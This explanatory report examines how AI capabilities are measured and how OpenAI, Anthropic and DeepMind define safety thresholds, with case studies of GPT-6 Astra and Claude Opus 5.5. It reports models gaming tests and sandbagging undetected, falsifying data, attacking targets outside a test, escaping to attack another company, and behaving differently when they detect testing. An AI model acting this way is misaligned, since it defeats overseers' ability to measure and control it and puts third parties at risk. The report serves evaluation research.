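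The problem began before Sol. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR stressed that people should take METR's warnings about noise literally.

Suppose developers had agreed to stop at a horizon of 16 hours. METR's standard method gives Sol a best estimate comfortably below that limit, but the interval extends well above it. A rule based on the best estimate would let the developer continue, while one that required the whole interval to be below 16 hours would stop it. If the agreement didn't specify how to score cheating, the developer could also dispute which estimate to use.

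METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It instead used OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. Using other evidence was sensible, though some of it came from OpenAI, which developed Sol.

METR has since extended its tests to include much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks should help measure the time horizons of stronger models, but they don't settle how to score a model that cheats. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

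### One model and two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple two-dimensional puzzle games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the aim and then achieve it. The score depends partly on how many actions the player needs compared with a human baseline. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, set that baseline by testing about 500 members of the public and taking, for each level, the median number of actions among those who completed it.

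On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for it, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. Its Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, these features preserve the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condense the record when it grows too long.

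The two headline scores also differ in how much reasoning effort the testers allowed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results that separate the two effects.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapter, reasoning effort made little difference to Astra's performance. Even with no extra reasoning, Astra did better with the adapter than it did with the Standard harness at the highest reasoning effort the testers allowed. The adapter also cost less at every effort level, so greater spending on computing doesn't explain the gap.

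OpenAI had complained about the benchmark's official harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest moves when the history grew long. A person in that position would have to work out the game again at every turn from an incomplete list of moves. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and condensed the history, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI argues that tests should use these settings because it trains its models with them and uses them in its products.

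OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but its argument is good if the aim is to find out what a model can do with suitable tools. ARC Prize also has a reasonable position: it wants to compare models from different developers under equal conditions, and believes that a truly general AI should cope with the Standard harness. An agreement to stop when a model scores 80 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 would need to name the harness, because Astra's results on the same day would have required a stop under one harness and allowed it to continue under another.

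The missing detail caused confusion almost immediately. OpenAI presented the 99.9 per cent in its launch announcement as reaching the benchmark's ceiling, and many news reports compared it with Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out the mistake and admits that the outlet had made it too. On the Standard harness, the score still rose by a very large amount, from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent.

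Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, claims that its harness raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.16 to 99.95 per cent. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and the two scores may not come from the same games. If the claim is true, an older model could do far more than its official score suggested, and anyone who treated that score as an upper limit would have found out too late.

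### Whether a score represents the ability

Testers could specify every part of a definition and still measure the wrong thing. Social scientists call an ability such as mathematical reasoning a construct, because nobody can measure it directly the way they can measure height. A test has construct validity to the extent that its scores are evidence about the construct and not about something else.

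*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two ways to check whether a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Scores on different tests of the same ability should be similar (convergent validity), and they should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If models' scores on four mathematics tests rise and fall together, that is some evidence that the tests measure the same ability. But if those scores correlate just as strongly with scores on a reading test, the mathematics tests may be measuring some more general ability.

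Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks. About 78 per cent of the benchmarks defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, so only about 41 per cent of all the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. Fewer than 10 per cent used complete real-world tasks, and just over half came with any evidence of construct validity.

A test can mislead even when it is scored correctly. Bean and colleagues give the example of an American mathematics competition that many developers use as a benchmark. The competition forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with, and a model could do well on it but still struggle with larger numbers. The researchers recommend that designers state what a definition excludes as well as what it covers, for example that repeating a memorised answer is not reasoning.

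The review covers papers from leading academic conferences up to 2024, and when two experts read the same paper, their judgements agreed only moderately. It is still good evidence that even specialists often start measuring before they have decided what they want to measure, though it doesn't show that developers' own safety tests have the same faults.

METR's time horizon has a related weakness. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own account of how its tasks differ from real work: a computer can score them, they don't involve other agents, they rarely require careful use of limited resources, and mistakes seldom have lasting consequences. A model that can do longer programming tasks than its predecessor is probably better at programming in general, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that we can learn almost nothing from the measure about whether AI will soon replace large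 numbers of workers. But the number of hours is much harder to apply to other work.

OpenAI's measurements suggest that its own research is much harder for agents than METR's tasks are. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded at 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. That implies a 50 per cent horizon of perhaps two or three hours, while METR's tasks put Astra's at about a week. Success rates also differed by kind of work. They were 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

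In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam makes a similar comparison at 80 per cent reliability. He calculates that estimates based on METR's measure are 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. Some of this gap may come from how he extends METR's trend to newer models, and the companies decided for themselves what counted as success. But he is right that an agreement based on "a horizon of one week" would mean very different things depending on whose tasks it used.

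METR's newest tests include some work that a computer can't score. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such results matter a good deal for judging whether AI could run a research programme, and a time horizon on programming tasks doesn't capture them.

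### Artificial general intelligence

Developers often mention artificial general intelligence (AGI) but disagree about what it means. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition includes an ability and a rough human comparison but leaves much else open. "Most" could refer to occupations, working hours or wages, and "humans" could mean average workers or the best ones. The Charter also doesn't specify whether physical work counts. If it does, a model that could do every office job but no physical work might qualify when "most" is measured by wages and fail when it is measured by hours.

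The wording adequately described what OpenAI hoped to build. It is much less suitable for deciding when an obligation begins, although OpenAI's contract with Microsoft once relied on the term.

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris, Shane Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind, replaced a single threshold for AGI with a scale. It rates performance separately from generality, so a program that only plays chess can be superhuman without being general. "Emerging" AGI is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks. "Competent" AGI matches at least the median skilled adult, "expert" AGI the 90th percentile and "virtuoso" AGI the 99th, and "superhuman" AGI outperforms everyone. The paper rated the leading chatbots of 2023 as emerging AGI.

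This defines the human comparison much more precisely than the Charter does. It also rates what a system can do even if nobody has deployed it, which suits a limit that should apply before release. But Morris and colleagues did not list the tasks to test. They thought any benchmark for AGI would have to keep adding new tasks, because nobody could list everything a general intelligence should be able to do. Two testers using the same scale could therefore choose different tasks and give the same model different ratings.

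*A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Yoshua Bengio and many others, specifies what to test. It defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The definition draws on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides intelligence into broad abilities and is based on decades of human test results. Hendrycks and colleagues selected ten of these abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, visual processing, speed and several kinds of memory. Each is worth 10 per cent, and a system that scores 100 per cent is an AGI.

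GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories, a combination that would be very unusual in a person. The total depends on the weights, which were chosen to favour breadth rather than derived from measurement. If long-term memory storage counted double, GPT-5's score would fall to about 52 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90 per cent and still be severely impaired by amnesia.

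ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This definition is based on learning, whereas the Charter's is based on work and the one by Hendrycks and colleagues is based on a broad set of mental abilities. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the ARC-AGI-3 levels, but ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals and the real world often has neither.

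None of these definitions of AGI is a very good trigger for slowing down AI research. A model could automate much of that research while failing tests of hearing or memory, and its developer could truthfully say that it hadn't built AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues have a separate category for an AI that can carry out all of AI research and development by itself. Developers worried about recursive self-improvement would do better to define that ability directly.

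### How the definition moves the forecast

People disagree about when AGI will arrive partly because they define it differently. The forecasting site Metaculus has questions about two versions. The "weakly general" system has to pass a Turing test (convince judges in conversation that it is human), resolve ambiguous sentences, do well on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam and learn an old video game. The other system has to pass a harder Turing test, answer exam questions across many subjects, write programs and direct a robot to assemble a complicated model car.

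In late July 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected the weakly general system in August 2028 and the other, which must be able to build a model car, in October 2032. Nearly 2,000 people forecast each date on the same site, so much of the four-year gap probably comes from the definitions. The robotics requirement may account for a good part of it, and it might not matter to someone worried about AI research.

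The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about something more demanding, a system better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In its June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median forecast is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel gives an 80 per cent chance. Together, the experts' figures suggest roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050.

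"Every" matters a lot because one occupation that proves hard for AI could delay the date by years. But the Institute asked different people, who may expect slower progress than Metaculus's forecasters, so we can't attribute the whole gap between 2028 and 2050 to the definition. Separating the two effects would require asking the same panel about all three definitions. Until then, a politician who hears from one adviser that AGI is two years away and from another that it is 24 years away can't tell how much the advisers disagree.

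### Arguments for and against precision

People can check a precise claim. The Next Web could correct its comparison of Astra and Sol because ARC Prize had published the harness and effort used for each score. Readers who disagree with METR's treatment of cheating can use one of the other two estimates. If a company announces that it has achieved AGI without giving a result to check, critics can only argue about what the word means.

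Precision also lets developers settle a limit before they know whose model it will affect. Once a company has trained an expensive model, it has a strong reason to interpret a vague limit generously, and its competitors have just as strong a reason to interpret it strictly. Developers can agree on tasks, harness and scoring more easily while nobody is close to the limit. They lose this advantage if they leave the difficult parts until later, as they sometimes do in their safety policies.

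Results are easier to compare if everyone uses the same test, but it is hard to keep a test the same for long. METR had to add harder tasks as models improved, and found that the trend it measured was somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks. Developers who tied a limit to the old tasks would soon have a test that couldn't distinguish strong models from very strong ones. If they switched to new tasks, they would have to agree again on where to set the limit.

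A familiar objection is that people game any measure that becomes a target (Goodhart's law). Developers could train a model on tasks similar to the test to raise its score, or keep the score just below a limit. A model can also game a test without its developer wanting it to, as Sol's behaviour shows. Testers can keep the tasks secret, but then the companies bound by the limit have to trust a test they can't inspect.

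A number can also make a poor choice of tasks look more respectable than it is. "Eleven hours" sounds like a property of the model alone, but it also depends on the tasks and the scoring rule. With vague language, readers can at least tell that someone has made a judgement. This is a good reason to publish the choices behind a number, but a weak reason to omit the number, because a vague definition involves the same choices and makes them harder to see.

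Unforeseen abilities are a more serious problem. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz argues that AI will gain abilities nobody was considering, and that anyone with a fixed list of what it will do is "reasoning from a bad premise". He was writing after recent advances in codebreaking had alarmed the US government and several large companies. The Hugging Face incident supports his argument. Break-in tasks for single agents, however carefully specified, would not have revealed that hundreds of agents could organise an attack through a message board.

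Assessors therefore need some discretion, as METR did when its three estimates for Sol turned out to be unusable. But a developer can use that discretion to excuse a model it wants to keep. One possible compromise is that reaching the defined limit would always start the wait, and independent assessors could start it earlier if they found a danger the definition had missed. Developers would have to accept some unnecessary delays, and they would probably want a say in who the assessors were.

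## Capability thresholds in developers' safety policies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a safety policy promising to act when a model reaches certain levels of capability. All three policies cover help with biological weapons and the automation of AI research. They differ considerably in what the company must do once a model reaches one of those levels.

### What a threshold sets in motion

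OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, with two levels for each. A model at the High level would make an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level would create a new kind of danger, so OpenAI needs safeguards even during development. If a model reaches this level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. As of April 2025, it had not yet specified them.

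OpenAI first runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores chosen in advance as signs that a model may have reached a capability level. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, weighs the results with other evidence and makes a recommendation. Senior management then decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

Anthropic's original 2023 policy was stricter and, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next level. Anthropic gave up that approach in February 2026, mainly because competitors might carry on while it paused. The 8 July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) pairs each threshold with the company's own plans and with more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. For automated AI research, Anthropic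 plans to keep logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for problems. It recommends that developers also make a strong argument that no malicious insider, even the chief executive, could use the models to cause a catastrophe.

The firmest obligations in Anthropic's policy concern disclosure. The company must publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has already analysed. It must also get an outside review if a risk report covers a model above the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer, but it promises a delay only in certain situations that depend on its competitors.

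In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". Under the September 2025 version, the company tests models for early signs that they are approaching a level. Once a model reaches one, the company prepares a safety case (a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable) before releasing the model. For the levels that concern AI research, it also does this before large-scale internal use.

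OpenAI is rewriting its framework because models are now reaching levels that were hypothetical when it wrote most of the document in 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December 2026, and Anthropic does not appear to have changed its policy since July.

### Three definitions of AI that speeds up AI research

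All three companies try to define the point at which AI greatly accelerates the development of better AI.

| Policy and level | What the model must do | What people can measure | What calls for judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Researchers' output against 2024, in part | How good "highly performant" is; whether the help is equivalent |
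| OpenAI, Critical | Be a superhuman research scientist, or produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustainably for several months | Elapsed time | "Superhuman"; what counts as a generation; whether the pace is sustainable |
| Anthropic | Be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or help double the pace of AI progress | Cost, within a factor of five; rate of progress, once someone has chosen an index | Whether a replacement is full; what the pace would have been without AI; how much AI contributed |
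| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Have sped up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates | Historical rates, with the same need for an index | "Substantially"; whether AI was the cause |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Be able to do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost | Cost | Whether the automation is full |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds differ more than their similar wording suggests. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of its fivefold speed-up, which implies that the same progress took about 20 weeks in 2024. Anthropic's threshold requires only a doubling. A company working at three times its old pace could therefore be well above Anthropic's threshold and well below OpenAI's Critical level, though the two baselines differ. OpenAI's policy calls for a halt at its threshold, while Anthropic's calls mostly for analysis and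 review.

Anthropic has struggled with this definition. It added a threshold for AI research in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025, and revised it again in April and July 2026. In the July revision, it admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under that revision, if new ideas became twice as hard to find and AI made researchers twice as productive, Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, because progress would continue at the same pace. That makes sense if the purpose is to catch runaway self-improvement, but it also means that a company could come to depend on AI for much of its research without crossing it.

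OpenAI's High level is even harder to interpret. In September 2026, OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra was below it. But according to Rodriguez, the company also says its agents now do about three days of work for every day a human researcher works. An outsider might reasonably conclude that every researcher there has at least one assistant. OpenAI could reply that three days of an agent's work may be worth less than one day of a good engineer's, and the definition provides no way to decide between these views.

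OpenAI's tests don't establish whether a model has reached the threshold either. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests that include fixing real bugs that took researchers hours or days, writing faster code for OpenAI's own chips and improving the training of a small language model. These are sensible tests of parts of a researcher's job, but the threshold concerns the effect on the whole research staff.

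The blog post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the framework gives no criterion for a "superhuman" research scientist. It also points out that self-improvement was the only tracked category without an outside evaluator in the system card for GPT-5.5, an earlier model. Independent evaluators would help most with the terms in the last column of the table, but unless someone defined those terms, they would be substituting their own judgement for the company's.

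### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold is more concrete. A model is Critical if, without human help, it can build working zero-day exploits of "all severity levels" against many important, hardened systems. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, and a hardened system has extra defences. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

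People were already arguing about this wording in July, after the Hugging Face incident. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who noted that a model had used an unknown flaw to escape and attack another company. If that wasn't Critical, he said, OpenAI needed to explain "how this threshold works". The article suggests that the model might have to find a more severe flaw, such as one that gives control of a computer's operating system. The definition supports both readings. "All severity levels" suggests that minor flaws aren't enough, but nobody has said how many systems count as "many".

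OpenAI had to apply the definition to a different model, Astra. After several days of tests, the company announced on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical capabilities. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company immediately tightened security, paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet the new requirements, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. Under the framework, work on safeguards should begin when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, so OpenAI did not need to be certain before acting.

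The evidence became stronger over the next three weeks. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that some of the flaws were in its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used one it recalled from 2024. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test with 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws.

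Experts also asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, without offering any ideas of their own. It broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that the browser copy they had supplied lacked some of the usual defences, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026).

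The evidence doesn't clearly satisfy every part of the definition. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, but it saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI's own summary of the threshold mentions "well-protected systems" but omits the severity levels. Rodriguez uses a yes-or-no test, whether a model can find unknown flaws in software used by billions of people, and Astra passed it. That test is clearer than the framework's, and perhaps better.

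OpenAI was probably right to make the designation anyway. A model that can break into a current browser by itself is dangerous enough to justify the precautions, and OpenAI had no good reason to wait until the model had broken into "many" systems.

The policy was much vaguer about what should happen next. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but Astra arrived before the update. The company worked out its requirements over the summer and described them in public posts. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), for instance, explains that a serious alarm calls in staff, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors.

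OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development but never halted all of it. On 1 September it judged that the safeguards made the risk small enough for release. It launched Astra two days later, initially limiting the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. In tests with prompts designed to get round its training, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59 per cent for Sol. Further safeguards were meant to catch requests that Astra did not refuse. The threshold changed what OpenAI did, but the framework does not specify a required refusal rate, and the company decided for itself when it had done enough.

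### Claude Opus 5.5 and METR's doubling

Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5, which it released later in September, as having reached its threshold for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, but not its threshold for new kinds. It also found no sustained doubling of AI progress due to AI.

A model reaches the threshold for known weapons if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. For new weapons, the policy describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. The model must be able to replace an expert whom, if only the AI of 2023 existed, the team would have to recruit from a small number of world-leading specialists, perhaps hundreds. This human comparison is unusually careful, but it is very hard to test because nobody can assemble such a team and ask it to make a weapon.

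Treating Opus 5.5 as over the lower threshold probably placed little extra burden on Anthropic, because it already had the required protections from earlier models. If the model was actually below the threshold, the mistake would mean some unnecessary restrictions. The finding about AI research matters more here, partly because METR reported in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier.

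Anthropic had invited METR to examine internal data and interview staff. According to an Associated Press story carried by WPXI, METR's estimate concerns the models' ability to do "well specified tasks", and its researchers believe that much of the increase is due to help from AI. The two doublings measure different things, so METR's estimate does not show that Anthropic has crossed its own threshold.

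Anthropic's threshold is about models' capabilities in aggregate. Models may improve very quickly at tasks with clear instructions but much more slowly at deciding which research is worth doing, in which case METR's figure would be higher than a figure covering all their capabilities.

The comparisons also use different baselines. METR compared Anthropic's pace with that of a year earlier, when AI was already helping. Anthropic compares its pace with the rate it would otherwise expect and with its fastest progress over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. METR's doubling would put Anthropic at 2.4 times that record if AI had already made research 20 per cent faster than the record by late 2025, but at only 1.6 times if late 2025 was a slow period, at 80 per cent of the record.

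Even doubling the speed of research might not be enough to double the rate of progress. In the policy's example, computing power triples in a year and better methods make training three times as efficient, which together are worth a ninefold increase in computing power. Two years at that rate would give an 81-fold increase, so progress has doubled when a company achieves 81-fold in one year. If AI helps researchers improve their methods twice as fast but computing power still only triples, methods improve ninefold in a year and the total is 27-fold, which used to take a year and a half. To reach 81-fold, methods would have to improve 27-fold in a year, which is three times the original rate.

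So Anthropic and METR could both be right. Their findings were also two months apart, which is a long time at the current pace. But METR's estimate still puts the threshold uncomfortably close, since Anthropic's definition counts a doubling the company expects as well as one it has observed. A bare statement that the threshold hasn't been reached would no longer be very convincing, so Anthropic's next risk report should explain what rate it measured, which baseline it used and how much of the change it attributes to AI.

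### Showing that a model is below a threshold

One successful break-in proves that Astra can break into a browser, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the model might have succeeded with more time, better tools or different instructions. Astra needed 29 hours for its first success, so testers who stopped after a day would have recorded a failure. OpenAI therefore treats the results of any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do.

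Refusals cause a similar problem. One of OpenAI's biology tests asks about practical knowledge that rarely appears in print, and its indicative threshold is 80 per cent. Astra scored 63 per cent, but it had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90 per cent, so the scoring of refusals determined whether Astra crossed the threshold. OpenAI used the higher figure, which is the right choice for a safety test, though it may greatly overstate what Astra knows.

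Developers can avoid much of this by testing a "helpful-only" version of the model, trained not to refuse. OpenAI used one for most of its tests of the Critical level in biology. In one of them, models had to predict which bat coronaviruses could enter the cells of various mammals. Astra scored 0.42 and the helpful-only version 0.45, both far below the indicative threshold of 0.75. This suggests that refusals did little to lower Astra's score. OpenAI based the threshold on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and concedes that it was difficult to set.

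None of the four current tests placed Astra above the Critical threshold, and most of the gaps were fairly wide, so OpenAI's conclusion is probably correct. But these tests measure the ability to design a dangerous pathogen only indirectly, and a test that OpenAI is retiring shows how an indirect measure can fail. The model had to pick the one protein in each set of five that binds to a target. Astra got none right, although random guessing should succeed about a fifth of the time. Some earlier versions of the model had worked out from the name of a file setting that there was only one correct answer. Neither result is good evidence of how capable the models are in biology.

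### Models that recognise a test

A model that detects that it is being tested might behave better than usual or deliberately do badly. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1 per cent of samples at a very high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. Astra's rate rose to 50.6 per cent at the maximum setting. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the three days it had for testing, low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

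Rodriguez puts this more strongly, saying that testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe. Apollo's conclusion is narrower and concerns its own tests of deception and sabotage. It doesn't directly address whether Astra can break into a browser, since being in a test doesn't help a model find a flaw.

Astra showed less awareness of being tested when the test looked more like ordinary work. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had Astra continue them in a simulated environment. It showed awareness in 9.6 per cent of them, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol. Astra also produced about half as many serious warnings as Sol, and this difference remained when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had shown awareness. That is reassuring up to a point, but these figures cover only what a model writes in its reasoning, and Astra writes less than Sol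 and controls what it writes much better.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute simulated hard cybersecurity tests in which the internet seemed to be accessible by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the test in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet. It often considered that the environment might be fake. If it attacked only because it had correctly concluded this, it might behave better in the real world. But the Institute notes that other models have wrongly concluded that a real environment was simulated and then gone ahead.

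The main worry for capability thresholds is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly to hide an ability. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag, the model could do so without being caught by monitors built to detect it. There is no sign that Astra sandbagged of its own accord in the threshold tests. Still, a low score is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability if the model can hide its abilities. OpenAI's framework accounts for this by requiring either a test method that overcomes sandbagging or a cautious upper estimate of the score.

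### Small samples and the novice biology trial

Even genuine failures may be weak evidence that a model lacks a capability if it made few attempts. Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges in Irregular's main test. If we treat these as independent attempts at tasks of similar difficulty, its true success rate could still be as high as about 35 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below 1 per cent, Irregular would need about 300 failures in a row.

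Rare behaviour is particularly easy to miss. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. Apollo ran the same test on Sol only 100 times, which was enough to detect the behaviour because Sol falsified data in 36 of those runs. If Apollo had stopped at 100 runs with Astra, it would have had about an 84 per cent chance of seeing no falsification.

A trial with people is slower and much more expensive. In their policies, OpenAI and Anthropic both ask whether a model gives real help to a novice who wants to make a biological weapon. The obvious test is to give some novices a model and see whether they do better at harmless laboratory work. Hong and colleagues published such a trial in February 2026, randomly assigning 153 people to work with either AI models or only the internet on tasks that together resembled the steps needed to produce a virus. In the AI group, 5.2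 per cent completed the whole sequence, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet group.

Those percentages amount to about four people and five people, so we can learn almost nothing about the difference from them. The researchers learned more by combining results from the individual tasks. They estimated that AI made novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, but the interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made success anywhere from about a quarter less likely to more than two and a half times as likely.

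The trial couldn't answer this question, though the question was clear and the comparison well chosen. Researchers would need about 630 people, four times as many as took part, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting even a doubling from 6.6 per cent. OpenAI's threshold refers to "meaningful" assistance, which could well be less than a doubling, and detecting a smaller effect would take still more people.

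The participants also used models from mid-2025, which developers have since replaced several times, so the result is poor evidence about Astra or Opus 5.5 in either direction. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology as a precaution and says that further laboratory studies might change that classification. For a study of that size, researchers would have to recruit hundreds of novices and supervise them in a laboratory, and OpenAI would probably have released another model by the time the results were published.

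## Pretraining loss as a shared measure for limits

A laboratory trial with novices can take longer than the time between one model and the next. Pretraining loss is much quicker to obtain, since engineers can measure it on any day of training and can usually forecast it before training begins. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed pretraining loss as a common measure for limits on AI development, and Anthropic replied in December with figures of its own and some reservations.

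### What the number means

Language models work with tokens, pieces of text that are often a word or part of one. At every position in a text, a pretrained model gives each possible next token a probability. To measure the loss, engineers take text that they kept out of training, note the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms:

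loss = mean of −log *p*(next token)

Perplexity is the exponential of this, *e* to the power of the loss. Log-perplexity is therefore just another name for the loss.

Suppose a model assigns the correct token a probability of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 at four positions. The negative logarithms are 0.11, 0.22, 0.69 and 2.30, and the loss is their average, 0.83. The perplexity is 2.3, which means the model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among 2.3 equally likely tokens. The fourth token accounts for more than two-thirds of the summed loss.

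The loss also measures how far the model could compress the text, because a token to which the model assigns probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits to store. A file of a million four-byte tokens takes up four megabytes. A model with a loss of 0.8 nats per token on that file could compress it to about 144 kilobytes, not counting the model itself.

### OpenAI's curve

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, the company's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki calls a pretrained model a "compressor" and argues that progress on compression is the best guide to where AI is heading. He gives OpenAI's pretraining figures since GPT-3.5. The company measures them on a fixed snapshot of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The perplexities below assume natural logarithms, the usual convention.

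| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.80 | below 2.2 | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| One of these recent models | about 0.76 | 2.1 | New results on open mathematical problems |
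| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

These differences in loss look small next to the differences in capability. The model behind the original ChatGPT, with a loss of 0.99, typically gives the right token a probability of about 37 per cent, while a model that answers questions mathematicians have puzzled over for years, with a loss of 0.76, gives it about 47 per cent.

Part of the explanation is that most tokens in a program are easy to predict, such as a closing bracket or a name that has already appeared several times. Suppose only one token in a hundred depends on understanding what the program is for, and a new model raises the probability of getting those tokens right from 5 to 50 per cent. That would be a great advance, but it would lower the average loss by only 0.023.

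Until early this year, such a step would have taken about a year. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. At the newer rate, OpenAI would get from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, compared with nearly three years at the older rate.

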